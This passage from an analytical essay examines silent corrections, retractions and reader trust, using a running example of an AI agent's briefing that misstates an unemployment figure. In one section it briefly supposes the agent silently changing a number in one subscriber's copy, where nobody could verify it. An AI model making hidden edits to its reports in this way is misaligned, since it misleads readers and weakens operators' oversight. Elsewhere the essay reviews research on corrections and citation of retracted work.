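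A third publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, had discovered that the peer review for some conference papers was compromised, and publicly urged people not to cite them. It also quietly removed references from three introductions written by the conference chair. Aquarius and colleagues suspect it was trying to erase citations to the papers it had warned about. If so, the aim was reasonable, and the publisher could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence to explain the change.

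Some silent changes are too minor to need a notice. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, calls stealth corrections "very troubling", but a journal made one for her when it added the middle initial she had left out of her name. Because readers have limited attention, she is happy for publishers to make such fixes quietly, as long as there is a full version history and clear rules about which changes need a flag.

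### A minimum count

The 163 articles show that silent changes happen at several large publishers, but they give almost no indication of how often. To spot one, an investigator needs the versions from before and after the change, and few people keep the earlier version of a paper they have no reason to doubt. Aquarius said in Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles* that nobody knows the frequency because publishers make the changes in secret. His group assumes it has found a small minority of them.

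The share of papers that are silently changed is also unknown, because nobody has taken a random sample of papers, saved them on publication day and compared them with the live pages a few years later. The investigators mostly watched papers that someone had already criticised, so their list probably overrepresents serious problems such as duplicated images. Tom Heyman, a methodologist at Leiden University who studied public correction notices in psychology, noticed that the silent changes often seemed substantial, while the public notices regularly described changes as minor. Some of that difference may come from which papers people examined.

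*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) suggests that scientists hide errors because their only options for correcting a published paper are a retraction, which may wreck a career, and a short erratum, which later readers may miss. Software developers, by contrast, expect bugs and release patches for them. This explanation fits an author who swaps a figure after a complaint better than it fits a publisher that reshuffles its special issues.

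arXiv, a widely used website where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, keeps every version of a paper. Authors can submit a corrected version or withdraw the paper with an explanation. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) explains that the earlier versions stay available with their original dates in either case. The site's moderators force corrections or withdrawals for under 0.1% of submissions, and it is usually readers who notice that something is wrong.

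Old versions show what changed, but a reader may have to work out why. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper about using AI to review computer code, includes a dated log of its corrections and the reasons for them. On 13 September the paper withdrew its claim that a second round of review "does not subtract", meaning that it never loses planted bugs that the first round caught. The evidence showed only that no loss was observed in the sample. The withdrawn claim was also the paper's title, and this went unnoticed until 18 September, five days after the log entry. An agent's correction record could easily have the same problem if nothing connects each entry to every place where the claim appears.

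### Catching a silent change

People discovered all the silent changes in this section by comparing two versions of the same page. Sometimes a reader remembered the old version or had saved it. Tools like DiffEngine save pages automatically, and people already use such tools to track newspapers and thousands of government websites. They would work equally well on an AI company's safety policy or system card (its report on how it tested a model), since these are usually at public web addresses, where anyone can save them.

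Two copies of the BBC's guidance on removing online content differ on how to disclose changes. An archived copy from 2022 says the BBC should be transparent "at the point a user accesses content" if it has edited or removed something, or if the content is subject to a correction. A mirror copy from December 2025 still calls for transparency about removed or amended content, but it omits that phrase and no longer mentions corrections separately. Both versions allow exceptions for legal or editorial reasons. The newer one appears to give editors more freedom over where to put a notice. The copies don't show whether the BBC announced the change, so we can't fairly call it silent.

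Automatic saving has gaps. If a tool visits a page every six hours, a false figure that stays up for two hours may never be saved. The tool also visits only the addresses on its list, and a small agent-run briefing is unlikely to be on any such list.

Much of what agents produce is harder still to check, because it is written for one person. Suppose the agent writes a different version of the economic briefing for each of 500 subscribers, who read it by logging in to the operator's site. No archive can get past the login. If the agent changes 4.1% to 1.4% in one subscriber's copy, only that subscriber could notice, and only by remembering the old number or having saved the page. Comparing it with another subscriber's copy won't settle the matter, since the two never had the same wording. A screenshot may not convince anyone else, because screenshots are easy to fake.

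An emailed briefing is harder to change silently. The recipient has a dated copy that the operator normally can't overwrite, so the only way to fix a mistake is to send another message. An operator who wants subscribers to be able to check its corrections could email them every issue, including the ones they usually read on the site.

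## Do corrections inform readers, and what do they cost in trust?

A subscriber who reads the agent's correction learns that unemployment was 1.4% and that the agent had got it wrong. This gives the subscriber a more accurate picture of the economy but may lower their opinion of the agent. Experiments with news outlets suggest that corrections have both effects, and that the gain in accuracy is much larger than the loss of trust.

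### What one retraction did

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed. It included a post from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State group. The CBC and the New York Times had both run stories based on his claims and later retracted them.

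Participants rated how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. They then saw a second feed, chosen at random from five. One did not mention the story. The other four had a retraction from the CBC, a post from somebody else questioning the story, or both in either order. Participants answered the same questions again afterwards.

| Second feed | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
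|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Somebody else's challenge | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then challenge | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Challenge, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Both scales run from 1 to 4, and the changes are relative to the group that saw no correction. In that group, 63.3% thought the false claim was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53.2% of people who saw only the challenge and 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction.

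Trust in the CBC fell by 0.11 (standard error 0.03), the same average drop as if one person in nine had moved down one step on the scale and the other eight hadn't moved. To compare the effects on belief and trust, Freitag and colleagues divided each by the spread of people's answers, which gave 0.91 for belief and 0.12 for trust. By this measure, the retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs over seven times as much as it reduced their trust in the CBC.

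Admitting the error first did not protect trust in the CBC. People who saw the retraction before the challenge lost slightly more trust than people who saw the challenge first, though the difference could easily be chance. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, argues in Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) that outlets should admit errors because "you're going to take the hit anyway". His own figures only partly support this. When somebody else had challenged the story, trust in the CBC fell by 0.06 if it kept quiet and by 0.14 if it retracted. On trust alone, this gives operators a reason to keep quiet.

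The challenge in the experiment was mild, however. It was a question about why news organisations had published such an unreliable source, with no proof that the story was false. Someone who spots the 4.1% can link to the official table, and an operator who ignores that would probably lose more trust than the CBC did.

The evidence also comes from a single story by the CBC, an outlet few Americans know well, which withdrew the whole story rather than fixing one number. Correcting a transposed digit may reduce trust less. Trust fell most among people who had trusted the media most at the start, so an agent's most loyal subscribers may lose the most trust in it.

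### Why people say they like corrections

Dan Gillmor, another of the researchers, had predicted in a 2010 book that corrections would lead audiences to "believe you less but trust you more". He told Nieman Lab's readers that the result surprised and disappointed him. Earlier surveys had suggested he was right. Freitag and colleagues cite research in which people say they value news organisations that admit mistakes and view an error somewhat more kindly if it is corrected.

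The one earlier experiment they found was less encouraging. In Sweden in 2014, Karlsson and colleagues tested a news story with a minor correction about the cost of a water park. Readers trusted the story no more with the correction than without it.

The surveys and experiments probably reach different results because they ask people to compare different things. Someone answering a survey already knows that the newspaper made a mistake, and compares admitting it with hiding it. In the mock feed, people learned of the mistake from the retraction, so they compared the CBC with what they had thought of it a few minutes earlier. A person can prefer honest newspapers and still think less of one after learning that it published something false.

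Gillmor may also have been more right than he thought. The trust question was mostly about accuracy, so someone who admired the CBC's honesty but now doubted its reporting could well have given it a lower score. An experiment with separate questions about honesty and accuracy could settle this.

An outlet's reputation also affects how readers respond to corrections. In an experiment with 386 people, some read a corrected article on the New York Times website and others read it on Yahoo.com. Participants considered Yahoo less reputable, and those who read the article there paid more attention to the correction. The correction's position on the page changed how credible the article seemed, but this effect depended largely on the outlet. An unknown AI agent has less reputation than either outlet, so readers may pay even more attention to its corrections.

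### Correcting other people is different

Some of the research cited against corrections is about journalists who check other people's claims. In *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims* (Stein and Meyersohn, 2024), people read a fact check that confirmed or debunked a claim, for example that US congressional salaries had risen 231% in 30 years. About 10% strongly distrusted the journalist after a confirmation and about 22% after a debunking. Stein and Meyersohn think people react badly to anyone who points out somebody else's error.

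*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports similar results from two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people in total. Political fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the news, especially when the debunked claim suited their politics.

These results are a poor guide to how subscribers will react when an agent corrects its own unemployment figure, because the agent isn't making anyone else look bad. They would be a better guide for an agent that published a list of other people's errors.

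### When an AI system admits a mistake

Admitting errors does more for trust in experiments with AI systems, partly because researchers compare it with leaving an error unaddressed when people may already have noticed it. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people built LEGO cars with guidance from a chat assistant that made mistakes. They trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it did nothing to repair the damage, and telling them early tended to work better. But people building a car have a fair chance of noticing a wrong instruction themselves, while someone reading about unemployment is unlikely to notice an error.

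In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared a chatbot's admission of its own error with correction by another source. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot that made friendly small talk. Drew also repeated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the myth.

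All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. But on a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. One person in Dr. Kerry's group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

In Sen and Lee's experiment, participants viewed Drew more favorably when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it, at least in one short session with about 34 people per group in the reported tests. Sen and Lee also conclude that correcting itself didn't damage Drew's credibility, but the experiment can't establish this because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error and everybody saw a correction.

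A correction record on the operator's website is more like the web page in this experiment than like Drew. If the result holds for briefings, the operator should also have the agent itself announce the correction in the next issue, with a link to the record.

Researchers have also tested the wording of apologies. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) describes an experiment with 512 people in which an AI doctor regained more trust after a failure if it blamed itself rather than outside circumstances. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 162 people chose between pairs of chatbot apologies. They generally preferred apologies that explained the cause of the error to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. However, they preferred sympathy after a sexist answer and had no clear favourite when the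 chatbot had invented a citation. These preferences don't show whether people will trust the agent after the apology.

The wording of a correction may not matter much. In another experiment, 68 people watched a language model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Their trust dropped at once and recovered slowly, although the later answers were right, whichever of three repair strategies they saw. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the strategies.

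### Does repeating the error spread it?

Some editors worry that quoting a mistake in a correction exposes readers to it again. Ackerman's advice at NewsGuard to give the right information without repeating the error reflects that worry. Psychologists have studied two effects that seem to support the worry.

The continued influence effect is the tendency for a false claim to keep affecting people after a correction. *Would I lie to you?* describes the usual experiment, in which people rate a false claim, read a correction and rate the claim again. Their belief falls, but it generally stays higher than if they had never seen the claim. The effect is often larger when researchers ask indirect questions. For example, a subscriber who has read a correction might correctly say that unemployment is 1.4%, but still blame a fall in local house prices on high unemployment.

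This is a good reason to catch errors before publication or soon after, but not to omit the old figure from the correction, because the lasting effect comes from having believed 4.1% in the first place.

A better reason would be the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens people's belief in the false claim. But Freitag and colleagues, summarising recent research, describe this effect as extremely rare. *Separate Effects of Correction Formats and News Source Trustworthiness on Beliefs*, a paper on false headlines, summarises the evidence as showing that restating a false claim before correcting it lowers belief in it more than giving only the truth, which is the opposite of what Ackerman's advice assumes.

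*Correcting What's True* (Vraga and Bode, 2025) advises against sharing a false story to debunk it, because audiences take sharing as endorsement. An agent that reposts its old briefing with the rebuttal underneath risks appearing to endorse the error. Putting both numbers in one sentence, such as "We reported 4.1%, but the official figure is 1.4%", avoids this because the error is hard to share without the correction.

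Readers who never saw the 4.1% figure are probably better off with a page that omits it and links to a correction entry than with one that shows the old error in large type at the top. Most experiments on continued influence use people who have already seen the false claim, so they provide little evidence about people who first see it in a correction.

Telling subscribers which number was wrong will probably do more for them than a general warning that "this agent sometimes makes mistakes." This is an inference from Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), who tested attacks on the credibility of a person behind a false claim. Pointing out the person's conflict of interest reduced people's reliance on the claim, but correcting the claim itself reduced it more.

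False "corrections" can make people doubt true news, according to *The Power of the Crowd*, a short book about corrections by social media users. This is another reason not to make an agent so unsure of itself that it withdraws accurate statements.

Even a good correction may lose its effect over time. According to *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, which reports two experiments with 6,983 people, the influence of fact checks often fades quickly. In a British experiment with 1,841 people, a fact check about immigration and the health service changed beliefs at first, but the effect was gone by the follow-up survey. Freitag and colleagues took their second measurement within the same survey, so a month later, the share who still believed the false story might have been higher than 19.0%, and the loss of trust may also have faded.

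### After the tenth correction

Gillmor's newer hypothesis is that trust may grow over time if an outlet makes very few errors and corrects them in painful detail. Supporters of permanent records can fairly object that one retraction from an outlet people barely know does not test this. They need evidence from people who have seen a long run of statements and corrections from the same source.

The nearest evidence comes mostly from studies of robots. In an experiment that the University of Michigan reported, 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes, then apologised, denied the problem, explained it or promised to do better. *When Robots Say No* (2025) says that none of these responses fully restored trust, but adds that trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke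 a promise than after simpler attempts at repair, so an agent's corrections shouldn't promise "this won't happen again" unless the operator has fixed the cause.

Apologies also seem less effective at restoring trust in a robot's competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology largely restored people's confidence in how it communicated, but only partly restored their confidence in its ability to do the job.

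Evidence of improvement works better. Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which showing people that a system had improved raised their trust above its starting level. For the briefing, this might mean recording that software now compares every figure with the official table, then adding a few months later how many transposed digits have been found since.

Operators lose some business when users see their AI tools make errors, though less than one might expect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen an AI tool make one error bid an average of $0.27 to use it, compared with $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. The average bid fell by less than a quarter between one error and five.

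Much of the case for admitting errors rests on what happens to operators who hide them and get caught. Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested a similar situation with 1,500 people, using public health messages written by AI. When the institution disclosed the use of AI at the start, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less of it, but they still trusted the institution. When the use of AI came out afterwards, trust in the institution fell substantially. The messages weren't false, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that operators can lose trust when people discover a hidden error later.

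The less likely a silent fix is to be discovered, the more discovery must damage trust for admitting the error to be the better choice. Suppose that admitting an error lowers trust by 0.11 points, as it did for the CBC, and that one silent fix in ten is discovered. Discovery would then have to lower trust by more than 1.1 points, over a third of the distance from "none at all" to "a great deal", for admission to preserve more trust on average. Nobody has measured the actual loss for an AI agent.

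### Deserved trust

Most of these researchers treat more trust as the better outcome. It usually is for the operator, but whether it is better for the subscriber depends on how accurate the agent is.

In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no correction trusted the CBC most, because they didn't know that its story was false. Some fall in trust after a retraction is therefore reasonable. We can't say whether a fall of 0.11 was too large or too small, because one false story is weak evidence of how often the CBC gets things wrong.

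*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) proposes appropriate reliance as a target, which is better than trust. People rely appropriately on an AI system when they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments in *Human Trust in AI* and concludes that people make both mistakes.

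Several things that repair trust have little to do with accuracy. Chen and colleagues' AI doctor also repaired trust better when it gave emotional support or seemed more human. When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but this pattern did not appear when Dr. Kerry or the web page made the correction. In a study of 364 participants, Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) found that trust in an AI classifier depended on the timing and severity of its errors as well as its accuracy. An operator with a bad agent could use these effects to keep subscribers who ought to leave.

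*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a track record can bring trust into line with accuracy. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, the assistant was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

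| | Followed the assistant that had been right | Followed the assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never saw the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

People learned to tell a good assistant from a bad one within a few conversations, but only if they saw the correct answers. In the first experiment, where everyone saw them, the always-right assistant persuaded 80% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, and this share rose to 95% by the fourth. For the always-wrong assistant, the share fell from 56% to 35%. It still persuaded 61% of people in the fifth conversation, which was about a question they had felt unsure of.

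This partly supports the argument for a long record. Across the four experiments, people tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start and relied on it less only after seeing it was wrong. Subscribers could therefore use a list of errors to avoid a bad agent, but the list wouldn't show how many statements were correct. Corrections also arrive late, nine days in the case of the 4.1% figure, whereas Jones and colleagues gave people the answer right after each conversation.

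An operator could get closer to those conditions by publishing an accuracy score next to the corrections. A random check like the one that found eight errors in 200 statements would give a score of about 96%. Subscribers could use these scores to compare agents, which they can't safely do using the lengths of correction lists.

The explanation in each entry also needs some caution. Participants in the first experiment judged fairly well how often the assistant was wrong, but not why. Those with the always-wrong assistant thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. An entry that gave the true cause would help them, but they would have to trust the operator that it was true.

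A persuasive explanation can also make people accept something false. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on an AI system's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources. For the briefing, a link to the official table is more useful than a paragraph about how the digits got swapped, because a subscriber can open the table and see the 1.4%.

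## Does a retraction notice stop people using the retracted work?

Most subscribers who read the agent's correction will accept that unemployment is 1.4%. But that doesn't fix the newsletter that quoted 4.1% or the analyst's spreadsheet, or stop anyone from copying the figure from either of them next month. To learn whether a correction stops an error from spreading, researchers have to track the people who might reuse the error. The best evidence of this kind is about retracted scientific papers.

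A retraction closely resembles an entry in the correction record that an agent might keep, since the notice is dated and the paper normally stays on the journal's website. Scientists list the work they draw on, so anyone can count a paper's citations before and after the notice. There are also many retractions to study. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 62,735 retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database in October 2026.

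A citation is only a rough sign of use, because scientists sometimes cite papers to criticise them and sometimes use papers without citing them.

### Citations that never mention the notice

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied how biomedical authors write about a paper after its retraction. They took the 7,813 papers that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020, and searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing them. To allow for articles already in press, they counted only citations published after the calendar year of the retraction notice, which left 13,252 passages.

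They then searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and for references to the retraction notice. They read every match to discard irrelevant phrases like "withdrawal symptoms". Authors acknowledged the retraction in 722 passages, or 5.4%.

The passages appeared in much the same parts of an article as citations from before the retraction, mostly the introduction and discussion. About 5% were in methods sections, compared with 7% before retraction. An author is most likely to be building on the retracted work in that section, so most of these citations are probably background remarks. Such remarks do less damage than an experiment designed around a false result, but they still send readers to the paper without a warning.

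Many retracted papers attract few citations of any kind. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 212 (53%) of 397 randomly sampled retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the notice. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper received 637 of the total of 2,210. By Mohasel Arjomandi's figures, about one in 200 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 cites work retracted in an earlier year.

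These counts miss people who get the false result second-hand. Hsiao and Schneider discuss a case study that began with 35 later articles describing one retracted paper's methods or results. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of them used information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Someone who copies 4.1% from the newsletter and never sees the briefing is in the same position.

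### How far citations fall

Comparing a paper's citations before and after its retraction can make the notice seem more or less effective than it was. Citations to most papers rise for a few years and then fall, so a drop after retraction may only mean that the paper is getting old. If a journal retracts a paper within months, citations may rise afterwards because the paper had little time to collect any before. To correct for this, researchers usually compare each retracted paper with a similar one that wasn't retracted.

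Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared citations of over 3,000 retracted papers with citations of control papers chosen at random from the same journal and year. They counted citations for up to five years before and after the retraction notice. The retracted papers fell from 4.85 citations a year to 1.93, while the controls rose from 3.88 to 4.73.

| | Citations a year before the notice | Citations a year after the notice |
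|---|---|---|
| Retracted within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Matched controls | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Retracted later | 5.46 | 2.15 |
| Matched controls | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Papers retracted early ended up with 70% fewer citations than their controls, and papers retracted later with 52% fewer. Without the controls, early retraction would appear to have more than doubled a paper's citations.

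Newer figures are similar. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with controls from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls. That ratio fell to 0.66 one year after retraction and 0.47 after two years.

Another way to estimate the effect is to compare a paper's citations after retraction with its earlier trend. *Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports* does this for 218 retracted trials, using monthly counts for two years before and after each notice. Citations dropped 22.9% below the trend immediately after retraction (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 38.2%), then fell by a further 1.9% a month. Matched, unretracted trials showed no significant change. The paper reports a 45.7% shortfall after one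 year, apparently by adding the monthly percentages to the initial drop. Each monthly fall applies to a number that has already shrunk, so about 39% is more accurate.

That average depends heavily on two anaesthetists, Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt, whose frauds were widely reported in the press. They wrote 154 of the 218 trials, and citations to their work immediately fell by 48%. Citations to the other 64 trials did not drop significantly at first, but declined by 1.8% a month relative to the trend. At that rate, they would be about 20% below the trend after a year and 35% below it after two. An obscure agent's correction is more likely to resemble these 64 retractions than the widely reported ones.

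Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, suggest an explanation for why retractions work better for well-known findings. News of a retraction mainly interests people who have heard of the original finding, so they are the ones who pass it on. If few people know the finding, the news soon stops spreading, and some people who believe the finding never hear that it was wrong.

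They tested this on 5,256 retracted papers. They matched each one with papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly the same number of citations up to the retraction. The most cited papers lost the most citations, and their retractions got more attention in the news and on social media. The pattern was weaker for proportional losses. Among papers with any citations, the difference was statistically clear only between those with one to eight citations and those with more than 30.

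The model behind this idea oddly implies that a late retraction works better, because more people know the false claim by then. In Kühberger and colleagues' data, however, citations fell more after early retractions. Waiting would also leave the agent's operator with more copies of the 4.1% figure to track down.

### Why some studies find no effect

Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, conclude that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. They studied 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, and found 6,327 citations after retraction. Part of their evidence is that papers retracted longer ago had more post-retraction citations, with a median of 1 at six months and 23 at 66 months. But citations accumulate over time, so this pattern would appear even if retraction had halved the yearly citation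 rate.

Their own control group suggests that retraction did have an effect. They compared 87 of the retracted papers with 1,620 others from the same journals and months. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of citations after retraction. However, the odds that a paper collected more citations after the retraction date than before it were 38% lower for the retracted papers (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.96). This evidence is weaker than that from the larger matched studies, but it agrees with them.

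A 2026 preprint by Studd and three colleagues, covered in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, provides stronger evidence. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher. Members of the team had reported the papers to journals in 2019. By the time of the study, journals had retracted 23, published expressions of concern about 38, put other notices on 41 and left 70 without a notice. Citations rose, peaked and declined in much the same way for papers with and without notices.

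Delay is one likely reason. Citations peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication, and the notices appeared after five years on average, so many of the citations they might have prevented already existed. Studd and colleagues think the trials were by then embedded in the literature and in databases. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because citations still fell in the study of retracted trials dominated by Fujii and Boldt, where the median time to retraction was also more than five years.

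The choice of controls probably also matters. Kühberger and colleagues compared retracted papers with papers by unrelated authors, whereas Studd and colleagues' controls were Asemi's other trials, which faced the same allegations. If some scientists stopped trusting all his work, citations to both groups would fall and the comparison would not show the drop. Most of the notices on Asemi's trials were also milder than a retraction. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the study of 7,813 papers, told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the result would generalise. Studd and colleagues believe it does, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers.

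Results also differ by field, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that median citations fell from 4 before retraction to 1 afterwards, while *Post retraction citations among manuscripts reporting a radiology-imaging diagnostic method* reports no significant change in the citation rate. Both compare the same papers before and after retraction, so the results could reflect the papers' ages as much as citing habits in each field.

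The matched studies are the best guide, and they suggest that retraction typically cuts new citations by half or more within a couple of years, though by less when few people hear about it. Few of the remaining citations acknowledge the retraction, but that is compatible with this drop. Scientists who learn of a retraction may mostly just stop citing the paper, so the remaining citations would come mainly from people who never heard about it.

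### Wakefield's vaccine paper

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in The Lancet, a medical journal, that purported to link the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Ten of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. Kühberger and colleagues count 642 citations in the 12 years before the full retraction and 867 in the 12 years after, and give the paper as an example of retraction's limited effect.

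In *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019) had two reviewers classify each of 1,153 works that cited Wakefield's paper. The reviewers judged 838 to be negative and 94 to be supportive, including 15 with Wakefield as an author. By contrast, Scite, the automated service that Kühberger and colleagues relied on, labelled only eight of the citations as contrasting with the paper. That gap is a reason to worry about having software judge whether people still believe a retracted claim.

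Suelzer and colleagues also checked whether each work mentioned either retraction. Only 10 of the 57 works published in 2004 did. The share rose to 38.2% for 2005 to 2010 and 71.7% for 2011 to 2018, reaching 88.5% in 2018 alone. Even though this is one of the best-known retractions in medicine, 142 of the 502 works published between 2011 and 2018 mentioned neither notice.

Publicity is the most plausible reason for the rise, though the later notice was also stronger because it withdrew the whole paper. Acknowledgment of the retraction was also more common in other notorious cases. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier research that found 95 of 200 citations to two retracted Covid-19 papers acknowledged the retraction, while most studies of ordinary retracted papers found rates below 8%.

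Publicity can also bring a retracted paper new citations. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, compared retracted papers that had heavy news coverage after retraction with similar papers that had none. Yearly citations to the publicised papers rose. The researchers suggest that coverage leads to more citations by making a paper more visible. But they did not sort the citations by purpose, and the Wakefield case shows that many of the new ones could be warnings.

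The content of the coverage may matter more than the amount. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which official retraction notices did little to reduce citations, while unofficial posts, which gave more detail about the reasons and the investigation, seemed to help.

### Telling people directly

Scientists may keep citing retracted papers because they don't know about the retraction. Two randomised trials tested telling them by email, and both had disappointing results.

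DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly split 15,921 retracted papers into two nearly equal groups. In January and February 2024, their software, RetractoBot, sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in the first group. It sent none about the second group. The researchers waited three months, so that articles already in press could appear, and then counted new citations to both groups for a year. The difference in the mean citation rate was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), which is indistinguishable from zero.

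Of the 15,667 email recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6% said they had been unaware of all the retractions mentioned. There was about one reply for every 16 emails, and people who were surprised may have been more likely to answer, but the result still supports the idea that people use retracted work mainly because they don't know it has been retracted.

The most likely explanation for the null result is that the emails went to the wrong people. Everyone who received one had already cited the paper and may not have planned to cite it again. The researchers counted new citations by anybody, and many of these would have come from scientists who had never cited the paper and so got no email. In the case of the briefing, this would be like emailing the newsletter's writer about the 4.1% and then checking whether the newsletter's readers had stopped repeating it. The trial doesn't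 show whether the recipients changed their own behaviour. DeVito and colleagues also point out that citation software increasingly warns users about retracted papers. These warnings would discourage citations in both groups and so shrink any difference between them.

A few of those who cite retracted work may not care that it was retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi found that journals later retracted 0.27% of biomedical papers with one retracted reference, compared with 0.035% of those with none. Within the same journal and year, papers that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of later retraction. Some of these papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, and a retraction notice won't change what they cite. But since more than 99% of the papers citing retracted work were not retracted, dishonest authors probably account for only a small part of the problem.

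In the other trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues asked people to correct work they had already published. They started with 27 retracted trials in osteoporosis and neurology, all from one research group, and found 88 reviews and clinical guidelines that had used these trials as evidence without noting the retraction. Two researchers judged that 45 of the 88 had findings that would probably change if the retracted trials were removed, and that the change would be substantial in 39.

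Two of the 88 were corrected before the emails went out, which left 86. The researchers randomly chose whether to email one author or up to three, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. They sent up to three emails if nobody replied.

The researchers got a reply about 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made no significant difference. A year later, only nine of the publications had a correction. Neither the extra recipients nor the seriousness of the problem made a correction more likely.

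The researchers sent at least one email about every publication in the trial, so the trial can't show how many corrections would have appeared without emails. It does show that emails are not enough, because many review authors knew by the end that their reviews relied on retracted trials, and most had left the reviews unchanged. Correcting a review means redoing the analysis, often years after the team has moved on to other work, and the authors may feel they get little credit for it.

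An agent's operator could reasonably expect better results, because changing 4.1% to 1.4% in a newsletter takes a minute. But the newsletter's writer would still have to admit the error to their readers, and the earlier evidence on trust gives them some reason not to.

### What depended on the retracted trials

Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question, and on the meta-analyses within them, which pool the results into one estimate. In the VITALITY study, published in the BMJ as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how much these estimates depended on retracted trials. They identified 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses from the published numbers, then recalculated the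 results without the retracted trials.

| What changed when the retracted trials came out | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A 2006 review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for preventing nausea after surgery. Across the 19 trials in the comparison, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those given granisetron. Sixteen of those trials were later retracted, and the remaining three showed no clear difference. The review's estimate of how often droperidol causes dizziness came from eight trials, all of which were also retracted.

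Xu and colleagues traced the 68 reviews with the most seriously affected results to 157 guidelines and similar documents, though the advice in these documents wasn't necessarily wrong. A 2014 guideline on nausea, for example, didn't use the review's comparison of the two drugs, but did cite the review when stating that the safety of anti-nausea drugs "is well established". Nobody has measured how many patients got worse treatment because of such errors.

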